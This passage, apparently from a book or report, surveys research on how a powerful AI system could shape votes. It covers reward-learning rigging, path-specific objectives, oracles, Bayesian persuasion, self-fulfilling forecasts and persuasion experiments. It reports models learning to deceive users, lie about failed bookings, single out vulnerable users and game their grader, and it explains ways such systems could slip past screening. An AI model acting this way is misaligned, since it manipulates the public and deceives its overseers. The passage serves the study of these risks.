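Caution would also stop the system from giving much useful advice. Cognitive states include beliefs, so if a citizen wrongly expects the network to halve her bill and the system corrects her, it has influenced her by the model's definition. Under the constrained objective, it would have to leave her mistaken unless she would have learned the truth anyway. Carroll and colleagues think it would usually be better to model beliefs separately from preferences, though the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

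One could object that the example assumes its conclusion, because if the converted Bob really gains 100 points at every step, the system may be doing him a favour by converting him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this adds up the scores of two different selves as though they shared a scale, which is controversial. A sceptical Bob who knew the rule could also protect himself by scoring his own conversion at −10,000, and the converted Bob could respond with a larger number. Giving everyone one vote prevents this kind of exaggeration, but it also prevents today's voters from registering how strongly they object to being changed, while the people they become will vote repeatedly.

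Under all eight objectives, the designer either permits influence that people may not want or gives up much of what makes the system useful. The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues present them only as proof that each objective can fail. The examples do not show how often the failures would occur in a real country.

Several of the objectives also need a baseline, the state of opinion without the system's influence. In the model, this is the state of opinion that results if the system does nothing. In a country that already gets its power and most of its advice from the system, "doing nothing" might mean that the system goes silent, that it keeps behaving as it did last year, or that nobody ever built it, and each would give a different baseline.

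### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive to change people's preferences by changing how a system learns what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn its reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends, and banking pays 10 while medicine pays 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking the mother and is only choosing the better-paid goal.

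Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it will learn on average. A process meets the stricter standard of being uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals which answer is right.

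A process can be unriggable and still open to abuse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. The chance that it ends up trying to make white win is one half either way, so reversing the rule rigs nothing on average. But the agent will reverse it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a system might leave the overall chance of a yes vote unchanged while arranging for voters to say yes when the work is easy and no when it is hard.

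Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent lost 0.1 points with each move and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the agent already had the information that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of a possible 9.9. When it had the information that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Its objective gave the two careers equal weight until it asked, so it went straight for the money. This scored 4.9 points under the agent's own objective but −0.1 under the correct standard. A system under popular command could similarly delay a ballot that it expected to lose. Its old orders would remain vague, and it could keep following the interpretation that scored best.

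Their remedy is to refer the agent to a judgement it cannot influence. They imagine telling it to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that note itself, but not if the envelope was sealed an hour ago. Writing the note also wouldn't help if the instruction referred to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, because the agent's own note doesn't change that.

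Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable like this, which guarantees that the agent gains nothing by altering the answer, because it cannot affect the answer that counts. Popular command, however, depends on answers the system can affect. Suppose 54% of citizens vote for the extension after a year of the system's advice, and the system calculates that without the advice 52% would have voted against. If it follows the ballot, it still gains from its influence, and if it follows its calculation, it overrules the voters, who cannot check the calculation. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. That conflicts with the purpose of regular ballots, which is to let people modify their orders.

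### Ignoring the effects that run through opinion

Another approach lets the system obey the real vote but gives it no credit for changing the vote. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what would be good for them and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

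One kind of model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an intuitive version of this test, which is whether the agent's score would depend on how it affected public opinion if it could choose that effect separately from all its others. A path-specific objective breaks the chain through public opinion by scoring each action as though opinion had developed in some default way, whatever the action really did to it.

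Suppose the system's score is the usefulness of its answer plus the percentage chance that voters approve the extension. A plain answer has a usefulness of 15 and leaves the chance at 50, for a score of 65. A slanted answer has a usefulness of 10 but raises the chance to 60, for a score of 70, so an ordinary objective favours the slanted answer. A path-specific objective counts the chance as 50 in both cases. The plain answer then scores 65 and the slanted one 60, so the system has no reason to slant its answer.

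Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which is optimal under such an objective has no incentive to control the delicate part. They do not prove that it will leave that part alone, or that it won't take advantage of a change in it. In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. The path-specific agent goes the long way round, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A system built like this would not deliberately scare voters into approving the extension, but if one of its answers happened to scare them into voting for it, the system would build it.

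The method also depends on the default. The designers could simulate how opinion would have developed under some trusted policy, use a rule of thumb about how it usually changes, or assume it stays as it is now. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot establish the effects the calculation needs, so the designers must rely on further assumptions or a simulation. For a country's political opinions, an AI system would probably have to provide the simulation.

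Carroll and colleagues class this approach with their "natural shifts" objective, which still pushes Derek into poetry because his original ambition, which he would have kept if left alone, favours a life that will change him. Removing the link between opinion and the score does not prevent this, because the system still changes him while pursuing something else that raises its score.

### Answers that nobody reads

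In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an oracle only on the answers that nobody reads.

Each time someone asks the oracle a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", which means that people never see the answer. An automatic process instead stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. A suitable score is −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o is the forecast, because the oracle then does best by reporting the average outcome it actually expects. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a score of zero before anyone reads the answer. It can't improve its score by persuading people, because its score is always zero when people read the answer. But it must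 answer every question carefully, because it doesn't know in advance which answers will be scored for accuracy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the effect of publishing forecasts, using a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, it earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones, because it predicted what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats such feedback as a basic problem for oracles, because their advice can change the outcome they are predicting.

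The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring and somebody can eventually measure the answer to the question. "What will the average bill be in five years if we build the network?" might qualify, as long as the country sometimes built the network after an erasure, but "Should I vote for it?" would not.

The design would also be awkward to use with millions of people. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody must put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then forecast a world in which people read the second's answer, not a world without such advice. The same problem would arise if the system withheld its answer from one citizen while her neighbour received one. An erasure would therefore have to cover the whole country at once, for as long as it took to find out what happened to bills. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI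 Systems* (2021) avoids this by having the erasure happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. No one has to go without an answer, but the design then depends on how accurately the oracle models a country that never receives its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a simpler oracle that has to choose from a short list of approved answers. They were worried about the oracle escaping human control. A yes-or-no answer is very unlikely to lead to that, but it could easily decide a referendum.

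### Influence without an incentive

Citizens read most of the oracle's answers, and an answer can change a vote even if the oracle gains nothing from the change. The path-specific system can also change preferences without having an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of a content recommender, in which people gradually became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift but did not stop it, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

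Side effects need not cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still radicalise one user after another by showing them what interests them most. In the energy example, the clearest explanation of the network might also be the one that makes it sound most attractive. A system designed only to explain clearly would then consistently push people towards yes.

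Removing a system's incentive to change preferences still helps. A system that searched for the most effective way to change a vote would probably do far more damage than one that changed it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call something "stable" if accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. Their analogy is a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already think for themselves and are influenced by others in many directions. This reason is weaker if most people take their advice from one system, because its accidental effects could all push them in the same direction.

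### What training has produced

These designs assume that a system ends up pursuing the objective its developers chose. Two sets of experiments provide evidence about that assumption and about whether rewarding approval leads to manipulation in practice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In one setting, only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the model learned to recognise them from background details and behave badly only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed nothing unusual.

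On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user already believed, however extreme, and did not try to convert anyone. This is consistent with the Bob example, because the political conversations lasted for a single exchange and converting Bob only becomes worthwhile at the third step. Williams and colleagues also tried planning over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore support the prediction that a system will exploit whoever scores it, but they don't show whether it would reshape their preferences over years.

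The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then began to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic because its users had a good experience after making a harmful choice.

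More recent evidence concerns what larger models learn to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward. Because the two usually lead to the same behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents that set them apart. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences.

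They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version from the training run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training seems to have made the model much more responsive to its grader. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks in which the disagreement was only about programming style.

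If a superintelligence developed in this way, a carefully designed objective might shape its answers only while it believed the objective was being enforced. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to be least reliable where oversight is weak or absent. A private conversation that no one reviews could be one such case. And if the public's approval served as the grade, the system would have the same incentive that converted Bob. The experiments fall well short of showing this, however, because the tasks mostly involved code, the model had not had the safety training that a released product would get, and nobody's opinions were at stake.

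### Governing how preferences change

No objective in these models both prevents unwanted influence and keeps the system useful, so designers might regulate the influence directly. Kanwal and Tran propose this in the paper that introduced constructive alignment. They treat alignment as an engineering control problem in which the designer keeps the path of people's preferences within acceptable limits over time, much as a thermostat does with temperature. They want that path to remain coherent and well grounded in evidence, to stay within bounds that guard against manipulation, and to leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. People should also endorse it on reflection, but this test becomes circular when the system has shaped the people who reflect.

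Unlike the objectives in the table, the proposal doesn't have to pick one version of a person and serve that version's wishes. It could let Diana change and protect Bob, if an assessor found that her new preferences rested on sound evidence and his did not. This requires outside judgement, because the scores alone don't show whether preferences rest on sound evidence.

Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to basic values. Each layer could have different limits on how far the system may influence it. The system might be free to change a citizen's mind about a practical question, such as whether pylons or batteries are the better way to keep her lights on, but have to be much more careful with anything likely to change how much she values the forest. The boundary would not always be clear, because someone who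 learns that her lights depend on pylons may gradually come to care less about trees.

Somebody would have to set the limits and measure whether the system kept to them. When the public commands the system, voters are the natural choice. But if they set the limits after years of the system's advice, the limits would reflect that advice. Setting them beforehand would bind later citizens to the choices of people who had never used the system.

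## Models of how truthful information and forecasts can decide a vote

A system could decide many ballots without lying or changing what anyone wants. Economists have shown with models that whoever chooses what voters learn can lead them to a particular result, even if the voters know their own interests and draw the right conclusions from what they learn.

### A test designed to win approval

Suppose voters think the proposed energy network is 30% likely to be safe, and will approve it if that figure reaches 50%. The system can test the design before the ballot, and it chooses which test to run. It must publish the result, and voters know how often the test makes each kind of mistake.

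The superintelligence picks a test that always recommends a safe design and recommends an unsafe one with probability 3/7. Suppose there are 100 designs, of which 30 are safe. The test recommends all 30 safe designs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the recommended designs are safe, so voters who see a recommendation correctly put the chance that the design is safe at 50% and approve it. They approve 60 designs in total, compared with none if there were no test and 30 if the test were perfect.

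In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) apply the same numbers to a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. In the earlier example, stopping the flow of evidence at the right moment also gave 60%. The method hardly matters because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow prove, some test can produce any pattern of beliefs that averages out to the starting belief.

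Voters who reject a design after the system's test are certain that it is unsafe, while those who approve one are only just convinced. If they were any more confident, the system could have gotten a few more unsafe designs approved. The test therefore doesn't make their votes more accurate. Without it, they would reject all 100 designs and be correct on 70. With it, they rightly approve 30, rightly reject 40 and wrongly approve 30, so they are still correct on 70.

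The voters are no worse off, however. A person deciding alone can always ignore a test, so a test she understands can't make her decisions worse on average. She can also get a better test by being harder to convince. If voters required a 75% chance of safety, the system could pass only 10 unsafe designs along with the 30 safe ones, and approvals would fall to 40.

Even a system with no preference would have to choose a test, and most real tests are imperfect. Suppose 30 of 100 designs are safe, and voters approve every design that passes. One test might wrongly pass 20 unsafe designs, so voters would approve 50. Another might wrongly fail 20 safe designs, so voters would approve only 10. Both tests are right about 80 of the 100 designs, so a rule that required 80% accuracy would allow either.

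### When a majority decides

A voter can ignore a report, but she can't stop her neighbours from acting on it. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show how much this matters in *Persuading Voters*, using an example of three voters, who could equally be three regions of the same size. Suppose the network will benefit either the north, the south or the west, with equal probability, and harm the other two. The region that benefits gains 1.1 and the others lose 1 each. With no information, every region expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. With full information, the two losing regions still vote no.

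Now suppose the system investigates and names just one region that will lose. If it names the west, then the north and south each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. Their average gain is 0.05, so both vote yes. Whichever region the system names, the other two vote for the network and it passes. Every region is then 0.3 worse off on average than if the system had said nothing, even though every report was true and everyone understood it.

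Alonso and Câmara prove that under a simple majority, the test that is best for the persuader leaves most voters no better off than they would be with no test. It leaves most voters worse off when it wins over different coalitions with different results, as in the three regions.

This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the truth. Suppose everyone would approve a sound network and reject a faulty one, but one possible fault would mainly hurt the north and another would mainly hurt the south. A report that ruled out one of these faults could win over the region it would have hurt. If the west is easy to convince, that region and the west form a majority, and the country may approve a network with the other fault, which everyone would have rejected had they known about it.

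One remedy is to require a larger majority, because the system then has to convince voters who are more cautious. Suppose a proposal can win a simple majority with only the votes of people who require a 50% chance of safety, but needs the votes of people who require 75% to reach two-thirds. Moving to two-thirds would cut approvals from 60 designs to 40, and mistaken approvals from 30 to 10. Alonso and Câmara show that if voters rank the designs the same way and would have rejected the proposal without a test, most of them do at least as well under any larger majority as under a simple one. If they would also all make the same decision once they knew the truth, every voter does best under unanimity. Such agreement is unrealistic for a whole country, where a few people would oppose even a perfectly safe network and could veto it under a unanimity rule.

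Voters might instead threaten to reject any network that had not passed a fully informative test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would carry out this threat, because a majority would want the network once it had passed a fairly informative test.

### Separate answers to separate citizens

These results assume that everyone sees the same report, but the system mostly speaks to citizens one at a time. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes an election with seven voters in which private messages can guarantee victory for a candidate who would have no chance of winning with any public message.

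The system gains this extra power by no longer recommending unsafe designs to citizens whose votes it doesn't need. In the safety test, suppose it recommends all 30 safe designs to everybody, 60 of the unsafe designs to a bare majority of citizens chosen at random for each design, and the other 10 to nobody. Each citizen then receives about 60 recommendations, 30 for safe designs and about 30 for unsafe ones, and is right to treat each recommended design as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. But the country approves almost 90 designs, compared with 60 when the reports were public.

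This scheme would fail if enough citizens compared the system's answers, because the answers differ only when a design is unsafe. It would also fail if voters considered that a single vote matters only when the result is close, since the scheme produces close results only for unsafe designs. Few people reason like that before voting, but inspectors with a large sample of the system's answers could look for the pattern of differing answers.

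### What rival sources change

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader commits to a test whose error rates everyone knows, and cannot alter or hide the result. A politician might struggle to make that promise believable. An AI system could come closer, because inspectors could run it on thousands of old designs and publish how often it was wrong. The commitment helps the persuader, because voters would ignore the system's recommendations if they suspected that it would recommend every design. But if they wrongly believed that its test was perfect, the system could win every vote.

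The examples also assume that voters have no other source of information and can't investigate for themselves. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, ask what happens when several persuaders compete. Their answer depends on a persuader being able to add to the information that rivals provide but not remove any of it.

Suppose an opponent of the network can run a second test on the 60 designs that the system recommended. Voters are only just convinced that these are safe, so a little doubt would change their minds. The opponent could certify a few of the designs as definitely safe, which would lower voters' confidence in the rest to just under 50% and lead voters to reject them. The system would then have a reason to test the rejected designs again and win approval for some of the safe ones. Each side can gain by revealing more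 until voters know which designs are safe.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full disclosure is the only stable result when two persuaders want exactly opposite things and the gains from changing voters' beliefs are uneven enough, as they are when a threshold decides the vote. More generally, adding persuaders or making their aims more opposed never makes the set of stable results less informative. But two persuaders with the same aim may reveal no more than one would, so a second copy of the system would add little.

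A laboratory experiment in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* supports both parts of the theory. Lone persuaders chose unreliable tests, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and the people who received the results acted on them. When two rivals took turns revealing information publicly, they revealed more in total.

The theory gives rivals a great deal of ability, however. Each can run any test at no cost, and voters see which tests they chose. An opponent who could not understand the design of the network, or who had to ask the system for help in testing it, would be a much weaker check. (Whether rival AI advisers could fill this role is a question for the later discussion of safeguards.)

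### Forecasts that change what they predict

Citizens will also ask the system which side is going to win. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In reply, three scholars showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist even though people react to it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*. Herbert Simon showed this for elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed it for prices.

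Let F be the percentage of yes votes that the system announces, and R(F) the percentage that results. The forecast is accurate if R(F) = F, which makes F a fixed point of R. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the result, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

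An accurate public forecast may differ considerably from what the forecaster would have predicted in private. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast makes the leading side's supporters complacent, so fewer of them vote. Under its formula, announcing that a side has a 90% chance of winning reduces the chance to 64%. An announcement of about 78% is accurate, because the complacency it causes leaves the side with that same chance of winning.

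To find that number, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that human forecasters might therefore never find an accurate forecast, even if one exists. One may not exist if people's reactions jump at some point. Jordan (1980) also found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct forecast can fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. A superintelligence that knew its citizens well would have less trouble finding an accurate forecast where one existed, and they would probably be more inclined to believe it.

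### Two accurate forecasts of the same ballot

The argument from 1954 shows that at least one accurate forecast exists, but there may be more. Suppose 30% of citizens always vote yes, 30% always vote no, and 40% join whichever side the system expects to win. If the system announces that 30% will vote yes, the joiners vote no, and yes gets 30%. If it announces 70%, the joiners vote yes, and yes gets 70%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the system decides the ballot by choosing which to publish. It could also get the network approved by announcing 55%, but that forecast would be wrong by 15 points. A rule requiring accurate forecasts would forbid announcing 55% but still let the system choose whether the network is approved.

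Even a small share of joiners can decide the vote. If 48.5% of citizens always vote yes, 49.5% always vote no and 2% join the expected winner, then a forecast of a 48.5% yes vote and a forecast of a 50.5% yes vote would each prove accurate if published. The system could make either side win by choosing which forecast to publish, even though more people are firmly opposed than firmly in favour.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to. He calls people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it. He finds that in a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, an accurate public forecast is possible even if nobody could have made an accurate private one, because trackers act only on their expectations and the forecast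 determines those expectations.

The system can choose between accurate forecasts only if voters react strongly enough to them. If a one-point change in the forecast always moves the result by less than one point, there is only one accurate forecast. Voters in the first example react much more strongly, since changing the forecast from 49% to 51% moves the result by 40 points.

The evidence does not show how common such reactions are. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that polls may draw voters towards the leading party or the trailing one, and that published research disagrees about the strength of both effects. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) leaves open how much influence election betting markets have, because donors, journalists and campaigns respond to many other signals at the same time. A forecast from a system that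 almost everyone consulted would compete with fewer signals, so past elections may be a poor guide to its effect.

### Rewarding a forecaster for being right

Computer scientists call forecasts that affect their own outcomes "performative". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a performative forecaster can improve its accuracy either by learning to predict people better or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Rewarding a system for accuracy could therefore give it an incentive to influence voters even if it had no interest in which side won.

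*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and under the paper's formula, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would match the real chance of a run. Suppose the developers penalise the system by the square of its error, as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for forecasts that nobody reads. The average penalty is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast, because a 60% chance leaves the outcome less certain. But the system gets the lowest average penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly false, because the announcement raises the real chance of a run to only about 95%.

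Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. They design scoring methods for questions with two possible outcomes that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired. These methods are impractical because the stakes become exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, and because the forecaster still has a preference among the accurate forecasts. For questions with three or more outcomes, no scoring method of this kind can guarantee near-perfect honesty.

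A more promising approach is to train the forecaster as though its forecasts had no effect. Developers publish a forecast, observe the result, adjust the next forecast to match it and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an accurate forecast without rewarding the system for preferring one accurate forecast to another. However, the forecast it reaches can depend on where it starts. In the ballot with 40% joiners, a trial forecast of 45% yes would lead the forecaster to settle on 30%, while a trial forecast of 55% would lead it to settle on 70%. An arbitrary first forecast could therefore still decide whether the country built the network, even though the system would no longer be steering the vote on purpose.

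*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to be accurate on average however people react, even if a small change in the forecast changes their reaction abruptly, as long as it can choose some forecasts at random. In the paper's simplest example, announcing any probability up to 50% makes the true probability one point higher, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it will be right on average.

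That forecaster is honest but almost useless, because the event remains as likely to happen as not. If it announced 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and its forecasts would nearly always be close to the outcome. Developers who reward the forecaster for keeping its errors small would therefore encourage it to push events towards certainty. If they require only that its probabilities match how often events happen, they might get a forecaster that tells people very little.

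A good record also doesn't prove that the system hasn't influenced voters. Perdomo notes that when forecasts match outcomes this well, an observer may conclude that the forecaster is very good, even if the forecasts helped to cause the outcomes. A twenty-year record of correctly forecasting every vote in a country would look the same if the system had chosen the winners.

### What a rule of honesty would secure

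A rule requiring honesty and accuracy would stop the system from hiding an unfavourable test or misstating how often its tests were wrong, and inspectors could check its claims against what later happened. The rule would also limit how far the system could sway voters who reasoned correctly. If voters initially think there is a 30% chance that the network is safe and need that chance to be at least 50% before they approve it, no honest public test can win their approval more than 60% of the time, whereas a system that lied and was trusted could win it every time.

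The rule would leave the system free to choose between equally accurate tests, and between accurate forecasts that lead to opposite outcomes. Voters could narrow the first choice by requiring the system to use the most informative test available and give everyone the same results. A perfect test would remove that choice entirely. If every test made some errors, someone would still have to decide whether it was worse to build a dangerous network or to reject a safe one. Voters could settle that question of values before the testing began.

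The choice of forecast is harder to remove. The system could publish every accurate forecast together, saying that yes would get either 30% or 70% depending on which side people expected to win. This would favour neither side, but the 40% who want to join the winner would still have to guess which side will win. They might rely on a newspaper's poll, the size of a rally or the order in which the system listed the two numbers.

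## Experiments on deliberate persuasion by AI

The voters in the economists' models draw correct conclusions from whatever they learn. Real voters may be easier or harder to persuade, and researchers have run large experiments to measure how much an AI system can change their views. In each experiment, the researchers chose a side and instructed a language model to argue for it. The obedient system would have no such instruction, so the results are better evidence of how much it could change public opinion if it tried than of how much its ordinary advice would change it.

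### The effect of one conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them to take one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, but a summary of the published version gives 42,357, so many people probably took part more than once.

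The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group did, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained.

Chatbots can also change voters' choices between candidates. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as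 Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shifts in Canada and Poland reached about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the closest of the four to a vote under popular command.

Whether a ten-point shift on these scales changes a vote depends on where the voter started, so it does not mean that ten in every hundred voters switch sides. A citizen whose support for the energy network rises from 20 to 30 still votes no, while one who goes from 45 to 55 probably votes yes. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports more useful figures from David Rand, a senior author of both papers: about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, said that their voting intention had changed.

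### What made some models more persuasive

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then shape its responses with further training, called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of a model's scale, post-training, instructions and the information it had about the listener.

Across all the models, those given ten times as much computing power in initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The link was clear among models the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but they found no reliable link among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

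The researchers also tried post-training designed for persuasion. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Another method used a second model to predict how persuasive each of at least twelve possible replies would be, then sent the reply with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

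Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight sets of instructions. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to ask about their views at length before arguing, worked less well than the plain instruction.

Personal information added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that also found no advantage in highly customised messages. That research found no advantage in long conversations either, which conflicts with the British results. The British experiments gave the models fairly little personal information, namely how people had explained their initial opinion and,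 in some cases, their age, party and similar details. The models did not know about events like the night when a citizen's father's oxygen machine stopped. A system that remembered years of conversations might gain much more from tailoring, but these experiments did not test one.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants discussed British policies in text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to argue using facts.

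The researchers gave the human experts considerable help. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues they thought they could argue best, received pay for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were as follows:

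| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

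In the first two of their four studies, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI's average effect. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But a persuader trying to win a ballot needs the effect to last only until people vote, and a system that citizens consult every day could speak to them again on the morning of the vote.

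The comparison also applies only to typed conversations between strangers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not begin typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but they may have slowed the experts down, and speed turned out to matter.

### Persuasion by facts

The AI usually wrote 294 words per message and began replying in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

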